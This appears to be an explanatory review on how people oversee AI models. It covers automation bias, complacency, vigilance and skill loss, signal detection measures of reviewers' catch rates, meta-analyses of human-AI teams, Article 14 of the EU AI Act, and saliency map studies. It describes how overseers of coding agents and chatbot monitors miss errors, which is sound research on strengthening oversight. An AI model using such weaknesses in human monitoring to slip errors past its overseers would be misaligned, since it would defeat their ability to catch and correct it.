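# Human factors of interpretability and monitoring displays for people who oversee AI models

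## What overseers of AI models do, and how they come to miss errors

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to catch an AI system's mistakes and limit the resulting harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring, which is watching how the system runs and what it produces, and intervening, which ranges from correcting a single output to halting or retraining the system. An overseer is a person who checks a model's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or stop them.

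Overseers usually judge a model's output with the help of displays, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray, coloured words, the model's written reasoning, a dashboard, a log of steps or an alert. Some of these displays come from interpretability, the research field that tries to explain in human terms how a model arrives at its outputs, while others are plain monitoring tools. Designers intend them to expose errors, but a display can also make people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Psychologists found this problem in radar operators, pilots and control-room staff long before language models existed, and their experiments are still the place to start.

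### Three overseers

A developer might ask a coding agent, an AI model that can run commands and edit files, to find out why a test fails. Every few minutes the agent stops and shows her a command, such as one that deletes a folder of temporary files. She can approve it, refuse it or type a correction. To judge the command properly, she would have to know what is in the folder and what the agent did in its previous twenty steps. That information is in the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results, but it is several screens up and she also has a test to fix. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who wants the job done must also foresee what could go wrong with each step.

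At a company that runs a mental-health chatbot, a program called an automated monitor scores each conversation for signs of danger and puts the highest-scoring ones in a queue for a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the transcript, the score and perhaps a highlighted sentence. He can close the case, pass it to a clinician or report the chatbot's reply to its developers. He does not see the conversations that scored low. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, use a very similar example to show that the user and the overseer can be different people. In their example, a patient talks to the chatbot and staff watch for talk of suicide.

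The third overseer is an auditor who examines a model before its developer releases it. She has weeks to do her work, rather than the seconds available to the coding developer. She can run tests she chooses, read traces from simulated tasks and, if the developer allows it, look at views of the model's internals. She has no live actions to stop and acts through a report, which may delay the release or send the model back for more training. Ditz and colleagues point out that "human oversight" usually refers to people who watch a system while it runs, so on a narrow definition she is a borderline case. Her work is closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which deals with a system's behaviour across many tasks.

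Ditz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: enough knowledge of the system and of what an intervention will do, the power to change the outcome, control over one's own actions (which fatigue erodes), and the right intentions. The coding developer has ample power but hardly any time to acquire the knowledge. The auditor has more time to acquire it but less power to change the outcome. A display can supply knowledge only if the overseer is still paying attention.

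### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. For example, the transcript reviewer might escalate a harmless conversation because its score was high. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The reviewer might overlook an alarming reply because nothing in it was highlighted.

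Linda Skitka and her colleagues published the classic demonstration in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also had to press buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments.

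Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The task was not too hard, so something about having the aid made people stop looking. The measure was also lenient, because any response, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. Students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions, following an average of 3.92 of the six. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

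The aid still helped overall. Across all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and students without it averaged 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the scores were 83.03 and 71.85, so on the twelve where it failed, the aided students got about 5.6 right and the unaided about 11.8. If people kept relying on the aid in the same way, it would have to fail on roughly one event in five before they would do better without it. That calculation counts every event as equally important. If an overseer's rare failures are the most harmful ones, such as a deleted database or a missed suicide threat, an aid can raise the average score and still lead to more harm.

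Skitka also distinguishes two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it but give it less weight than the machine's advice. The difference matters to designers because displaying the contrary evidence prominently helps only if people never looked at it.

Complacency is a related failure that concerns watching more than deciding. The person checks an automated system too seldom because it has been working well. Researchers had mostly treated the two failures separately until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and looked for the mental processes the two have in common. They concluded that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Their model explains both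 failures in terms of attention, so a complacent operator need not be lazy. Someone using a joystick attends to whatever seems to need it, and a machine that has not failed all morning seems to need it least. The developer with a test to fix is in much the same position.

Interruptions can also cause alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings or approval requests when most of them turn out to need no action. Mitchell and colleagues describe a version of it among users of AI agents, "approval fatigue", in which people approve prompt after prompt and stop looking closely at what they approve. A coding agent that is nearly always right but still asks for approval can cause both complacency and alert fatigue in one afternoon.

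### Long watches and rare errors

People's attention can fail even without an automated adviser. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why people on watch seemed to become less attentive. He built a laboratory stand-in for a radar screen, on which a pointer moved around a clock-like face in regular steps, and watchers had to report the occasional double step. In two-hour sessions, the share of double steps they reported dropped by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more gradually. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, reports that urging Mackworth's watchers to be especially attentive had no effect.

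Psychologists still disagree about why detections fall during a watch. The watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or may stay equally sensitive but grow more reluctant to report anything doubtful. In 1963 two teams applied the same statistical method and reached opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory found growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. That same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that the watcher may not be attending for part of the watch, having looked away or drifted into thought. Such lapses would lower both correct reports and false alarms, and would be hard to distinguish in the data from the other two explanations combined. *The vigilance decrement* adds that a real loss of sensitivity has become harder to defend because so many studies recorded so few false alarms.

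A reviewer who has become reluctant to flag problems still sees the bad transcripts but lets them go as probably fine, while one whose attention has drifted doesn't see them, however well the display marks them.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if the errors are no harder to see. In a 1969 experiment, which the same review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds. The target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest, and between 2 and 36 percent of rows were targets. When this percentage, the base rate, was higher, people caught a larger share of the targets and also reported more that were not there.

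If a model improves until only one transcript in a thousand contains a dangerous reply, the reviewer has fewer dangerous replies to find but will probably find a smaller share of them. The results of the experiments with disks may not carry over fully to transcripts, because a reviewer can reread a transcript, whereas a flash or a double step is gone in a moment. But reviewers may not reread a transcript when it is the four-hundredth harmless one of the day.

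### Loss of skill

The mechanisms so far work within a shift, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes one that works over years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, and her paper makes an argument without reporting an experiment of its own. It begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

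People who no longer control a process by hand lose the ability to do so. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a plant smoothly from one level of output to another with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may be inexperienced again, and will have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve it easily only if they use it often. They build it by acting and seeing what happens, which monitoring alone doesn't let them do. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

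There is a short-term version too. She reports that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who steps in only when an alarm sounds has had no time to develop that feel.

Bainbridge points out that a plant's owners install a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". She concludes that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient technically. This conclusion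 applies directly to the design of displays.

Mitchell and colleagues think this mostly carries over to AI models. They cite recent studies that report loss of skill among people who use AI heavily, and developers who become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence as emerging. But the argument does not depend on that evidence alone, because developers who supervise an agent that writes in a programming language they have never used may never gain skill in it.

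### Trust, reliance and explanations

Skitka's students did what the aid told them nearly two times in three when it was wrong, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. When she asked them afterwards, they put its reliability at about 81 percent for prompting them and 82 percent for giving correct instructions; the true figure was 94 percent for both. Every one of them also remembered that the instruments were always accurate.

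Trust is an attitude, what a person believes about a system, while reliance is behaviour. Overtrust is believing the system more reliable than it is. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring. Attitude surely influences behaviour, but Skitka's figures show that people's reliance on a system does not always match their trust in it, so asking reviewers whether they trust a tool does not tell a company how many errors they let through.

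An explanation from the model can increase or decrease an overseer's reliance on it. It helps when it makes the model's work easy to check. If the agent wants to delete a folder and the display lists the folder's contents beside the command, the developer can see in seconds whether they are temporary files. The explanation has to give her something she can compare with the facts, and it has to look different when the model is wrong than when it is right.

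A model's explanation often does not help an overseer catch errors. A model can justify a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, and then the explanation only reassures. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In another study they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Explanations also take time to check. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Nobody can tell from how an explanation looks which of these effects will dominate.

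### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act now makes human oversight a design requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, and it mentions automation bias by name. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

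The article then requires that overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, and "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias". For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

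The clause on automation bias requires awareness, which Skitka's students already had. They knew the aid was fallible, remembered this and even exaggerated how fallible it was. A provider that puts a warning about automation bias in the manual may therefore satisfy a narrow reading of the clause without changing how many errors anyone catches. The broader duty, that people can "effectively" oversee the system, requires more, but the article doesn't specify a catch rate or a test.

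Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, among them biometric identification and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A coding agent at an ordinary software firm would normally fall under neither annex, so Article 14 would not apply to the developer's approval prompt.

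## How to measure whether a display helps people catch errors

The most direct way to measure whether oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires it to be, is to give reviewers outputs that the tester already knows to be right or wrong and count how many of each they flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing such counts with signal detection theory. The vigilance researchers used this method in 1963 to separate a watcher's sensitivity from a reluctance to report, and a display can change either.

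### Sensitivity and threshold

When a reviewer must either flag an output or let it pass, flagging a wrong output is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm and passing it is a correct rejection. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags.

Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything catches 100 percent of errors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain why in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Suppose every output arouses some suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer flags any output whose suspiciousness exceeds a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold catches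 more errors but also raises more false alarms. A good display should make wrong outputs look more different from correct ones, which the reviewer needs in order to catch more errors with fewer false alarms.

If suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and the curves are equally wide, the distance between their peaks measures the reviewer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations above or below the middle at which that proportion of the curve lies to the left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The threshold has its own formula:

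c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

It is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag, negative for one who flags readily, and 0 for one who has no bias either way.

Knowing whether reviewers differ in sensitivity or in threshold helps identify the remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they used different thresholds. Their instructors then told them to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

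### Two displays compared

Suppose a company has 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. One group of reviewers checks them with display A and a similar group with display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 950 | 95 | 285 |
| Catch rate H | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
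| Threshold c | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 12% |

For display A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, which gives a d′ of about 1.53. Reviewers with display B caught more errors, but they also flagged three times as many correct outputs. Their sensitivity was no higher, so B made them readier to flag outputs but no better at telling errors from correct outputs. With only 50 errors, the small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, but the difference in c is too large for that. If the reviewers with display A had been willing to flag 285 correct outputs, the theory predicts that they would have caught about 42 errors. The company might get most of B's benefit by keeping A and telling its reviewers to flag outputs more readily.

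Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here. Reviewers judged 885 of the 1,000 outputs correctly with display A and 705 with display B, but someone who passed every output without looking would judge 950 correctly.

B could still be the better choice. It catches ten more errors but raises 190 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed suicide threat surely does when a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time, but a missed clumsy variable name in a program does not. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, argue more generally for combining the value of each outcome with the ambiguity of the evidence in one model. This calculation also assumes that people will treat 325 flags as carefully as 125, which is doubtful because of alert fatigue.

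The formulas don't work when a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This happens often when each reviewer sees only a few errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, corrected for this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of targets, and doing the same for false alarms. A reviewer who catches five errors out of five then gets an H of 0.92. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), which reported a face-matching experiment, instead calculated d′ from the volunteers' average rates. The confidence intervals for d′ overlapped across all three conditions, so seeing an algorithm's answer beforehand did not clearly make people better or worse at telling faces apart.

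The assumption that both curves are equally wide is harder to fix, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider it particularly suspect. A tester cannot check it with flag-or-pass answers but can with ratings. If reviewers rate each output on six steps from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong", the tester can treat each boundary between steps as a threshold and plot the five resulting pairs of H and F as a curve. The area under this curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, and it does not depend on a particular reviewer's threshold for flagging an output.

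### What to compare with what

Testing what a display contributes requires four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's output, and the person with both the output and the display. The first condition shows how hard the task is for people without help. The second shows what would happen if everyone accepted the AI's outputs unchecked. The effect of the display is the difference in performance between the last two. A study that compares people who have the display only with unaided people wrongly includes the effect of the AI's output in the effect of the display.

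An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), shows why the first two conditions matter. The same kind of participants used the same interface, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still below the 73 percent the AI scored alone. On bird photographs, the AI alone again scored 73 percent, people alone scored 81 percent, and the two together scored 90 percent.

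When the budget allows, a fifth condition with a sham display is worth adding. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan showed one group the AI's label with a random heat map, which looked like an explanation but carried no information. If a real display does no better than a sham one, people are responding to the presence of a display rather than its content.

The standard a display must meet depends on the overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, where a person takes control when the AI fails; error detection, where the person catches the AI's mistakes; and synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Synergy is the most demanding standard. A person who reviews chatbot transcripts does the job if they catch dangerous replies without raising too many false alarms, even if they could not have written better replies themselves.

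### What the meta-analyses found

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

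Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. This shortfall occurred in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations performed better by 0.19, but with only 34 results that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

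Relative skill mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

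Checking an output is a decision task, and overseers increasingly check models that do the work better than they do, so many of them work under the conditions where the losses were largest. Those losses undermine the common assumption that adding a person to a good model can only help. They do not show that companies should remove overseers, because the experiments averaged scores for things like accuracy and quality, and such an average can hide a rare disaster among many small successes.

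In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, they had pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern barely changed. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

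Unlike the earlier review, *AutoAnalysis* associates explanations with larger gains over people alone. This is weak evidence that explanations help anyone catch errors, because the comparison is between experiments that differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory. The same result could also arise if explanations merely persuade people to agree with the model. When the model is usually better than the person, agreeing with it more often raises people's scores, but they also accept more of its mistakes.

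Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the poor average result partly reflects how researchers design experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though plausible values range from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those 10 papers could explain the difference.

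Their argument is still plausible, because people need to find out which outputs were wrong to learn when an explanation is a bad sign. A half-hour trial with newcomers may therefore underrate a display that would serve trained staff well. But real overseers often get no such feedback. A transcript reviewer who closes a case may never learn whether he should have passed it on, so the trials without feedback are the realistic ones for him.

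### Separating the AI's influence from the person's own mistakes

Suppose a reviewer accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI. This is overreliance by the usual definition, but she might have made the same mistake without the AI. To find out whether the AI misled her, the tester has to know what she would have decided alone.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that they measured appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten studies looked only at whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten compared each person's first answer with the final one and calculated two proportions. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.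 The remaining two studies used the same information to assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful overall.

A tester needs to report both the proportion of right advice that people accept and the proportion of wrong advice that they reject, because someone who always obeys the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. This is the same problem as with catch rates and false alarms, and signal detection can handle it in the same way if accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm.

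Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, did this with ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply weak discrimination between right and wrong advice (a d′ of about 0.4) and a clear leaning against the AI's advice. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 versions with explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how these changed either discrimination or the leaning.

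The students in Skitka's study did not have to give their own answer first, and they usually followed the instructions they were given even when those were wrong. People who have already given an answer may defend it, so asking for one before showing the advice can affect whether participants rely on the advice too much or too little.

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step procedure, in which people answer, see the AI's advice and may then revise. This provides the first answer needed for the calculations, but it makes people think about the case before they see the advice. A developer facing an approval prompt usually hasn't thought about the case beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the unaided answers in a separate round or from a separate group, but they then learn less about how each person's mind changed.

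Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which limits what a company can learn from the studies about its own staff. Seven of the studies simulated the AI instead of running one.

### Why trust, satisfaction and prediction mislead

Many evaluations rely on questionnaires, which are much easier to run than tests with known errors and control groups. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) shows what questionnaires can miss. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, first without an AI and then with one that was wrong on 12 of 40 pictures. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was small, while for the other, the disease was life-threatening and participants stood to lose a bonus three times as large.

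The high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's errors, although the effect was modest. Johnson had expected them to trust the AI less and accept fewer. Their median trust rating was 3.38, the same as the other group's, so a trust questionnaire alone would have shown no difference between the groups. The high-stakes group also spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI's help, so time spent is a doubtful sign of careful checking.

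A trust rating may help predict whether staff will use a tool at all. But a high rating can mean that the AI is reliable or, as Raees and Papangelis point out, that it tends to agree with the person rating it.

User satisfaction is a poor measure for a similar reason. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, cite work by Chen and colleagues in which participants often found explanations that pointed to the important features of a case easier to use, but were more accurate with explanations that showed similar cases.

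In their own experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found that neither style of explanation, nor the two together, improved people's reliance on the AI compared with showing its advice alone. Explanations that contained examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice, so a survey about clarity would have favoured the most harmful displays.

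Researchers can also test whether people can predict a model's output on a new case. This test is a stronger candidate because it requires some knowledge of the model, but it doesn't show whether people can tell when the output is wrong. A doctor may correctly predict that a model will classify a mole as harmless without knowing whether it is. If she has only learned to reproduce the model's classifications, she will make the same mistakes. Predicting the output helps her catch errors only if she also learns where the model goes wrong, for instance on photographs taken in poor light.

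Most research on explanations includes none of these tests. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They could confirm a test with people in 128, or 0.7 percent. The true share is probably higher, because they checked for tests only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey they cite found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested with users.

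Even the 128 papers offer limited evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. According to Suh and colleagues, many asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one.

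## Saliency maps on images

A saliency map is a kind of explanation that colours the parts of an input said to have most influenced a model's output. On a photograph or an X-ray, it usually appears as a heat map, with red where the influence was strongest. Researchers have often tested these maps with people. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies that measured how well people performed with saliency maps, and excluded studies that only asked whether people liked them. Most of the reviewed studies used image classifiers, which are models that put a picture into a category such as "lighthouse" or "pneumonia".

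Designers hope that a saliency map will help an overseer notice when a model has relied on the wrong part of an image. If a model reports pneumonia and the map's red patch lies on the patient's shoulder, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the model can also be wrong when the red patch is in the middle of the lungs, and then the map gives the doctor no warning and may reassure her.

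### How Grad-CAM makes a map

The most common method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 and about 57 percent of the studies in Müller's review used. It suits convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) applied it to a convolutional network that reads chest X-rays.

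The network reduces a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray to a 10 by 10 grid of cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one for each pattern detector, or channel, in the last layer. Aₖ(u, v) is how strongly channel k responds in the cell at position (u, v). The network averages each channel over the grid and combines the averages into a score, s, for each possible finding.

1. Choose the label to explain, usually the one the model gave.
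2. For each channel, calculate how much the label's score would change if the channel's response in a cell rose slightly. Average this over all N cells (here 100) to get the channel's weight: αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ(u, v).
3. In each cell, multiply every channel's response by its weight, add up the results, and replace a negative total with zero: L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(u, v)).
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

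Suppose only two channels matter, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where they respond with 4 and 1, the total is 1.8, and the cell turns red. In a cell where they respond with 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which the method sets to 0. The second cell contained evidence against the label, but on the map it looks the same as a cell with no evidence.

A map also doesn't show what the network detected in the influential pixels. Step 3 adds 1,024 channels together, so a red patch on a lung could come from a channel that responds to inflamed tissue or from one that responds to a tube a doctor has already inserted. The map can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as poor lighting. Programs usually scale the colours of each map separately, so the map for a weak score can be as red as the map for a strong one.

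### Predicting what a classifier will do

Several studies from 2020 and 2021 tested whether saliency maps help people predict a classifier's output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 people 14 photographs and asked whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each. Every photograph came with 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 examples, but not for the photograph they were judging. They predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for the other participants and about 50 percent expected from guessing.

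The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 84 percent of the listed features were things a map can mark, such as ears or legs. Among those who did not, the figure was 55 percent, and they mentioned colour or background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to neglect such general properties, which can also cause the network's errors. Overall, participants overestimated the network, predicting success 67 percent of the time when it succeeded on 43 percent of the photographs.

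Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told 150 online workers that a classifier had mislabelled an image and asked them to pick the label it had given from five options. The workers saw either the image alone or the image with five saliency maps from three methods. In the better-controlled of two experiments, separate groups judged the same 200 images, and workers identified the classifier's label 63 percent of the time with maps and 73 percent without. In the other experiment, they identified it 73 percent of the time with maps and 81 percent without.

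The maps reduced accuracy most for two kinds of classifier error. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy in the controlled experiment fell from 84 to 66 percent. When it had inferred an object from its surroundings, such as a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59 to 41 percent. In both cases the clue is in the whole object or scene, and the maps may have drawn people's attention to fragments. Shen and Huang mention other possible explanations, including interference among the five maps shown on one page.

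*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reported a much better result. In the study, 160 people judged which of two labels a classifier had given to each of 89 images. Some were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy but the classifier confidently gets wrong. Without any explanation, people assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. The paper's regression coefficients imply that they predicted about 26 percent of the classifier's errors on adversarial images and 27 percent of those on ordinary images. With saliency maps, they predicted 49 and 44 percent. Their accuracy on images the classifier got right fell from 97 to 95 percent.

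Signal detection theory can show how much of this gain came from better judgement. If predicting an error counts as a flag, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.6 for adversarial images and from 1.3 to 1.5 for ordinary ones. The maps also made people more inclined to expect an error, and that change in threshold alone accounts for about half of the gain on adversarial images and two-thirds of it on ordinary ones. The extra benefit on adversarial images may not be reliable, because *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), which built on the same task, found no clear difference between mistakes on adversarial and ordinary images in its pilot work.

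Folke's participants did not see the classifier's label, but an overseer usually does. Someone who sees a photograph of an accordion labeled "breastplate" can reject the label without a saliency map. The result therefore matters more to an auditor predicting where a classifier will fail than to a person checking its labels one by one.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested a task closer to an overseer's job in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 lay people a picture with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a second method called extremal perturbation, or the three most similar training images from the category the classifier had chosen. Another group saw a sham map from a program that marks whatever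 stands out in a picture, without using the classifier.

Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the picture to fool the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

| What people saw besides the label | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
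| Confidence and extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and sham map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM did not clearly beat the sham map on either everyday objects or dogs. Similar images worked best on everyday objects, where people could see that a bird lacked the colours of the species the classifier had named. On dogs, which most participants could not tell apart, people did significantly worse with either the similar images or the extremal perturbation maps than with the confidence score alone.

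The results changed when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted those for unaltered images to reflect a realistic share of errors, matching how often each kind of case occurs in the original datasets. On everyday objects, people with the best heat map were 88.8 percent accurate, compared with 84.8 percent for people with only the confidence score and 80.8 percent for the AI alone. On dogs, people with heat maps still fell short of the AI's 81.1 percent, but people shown similar images reached 82.9 percent.

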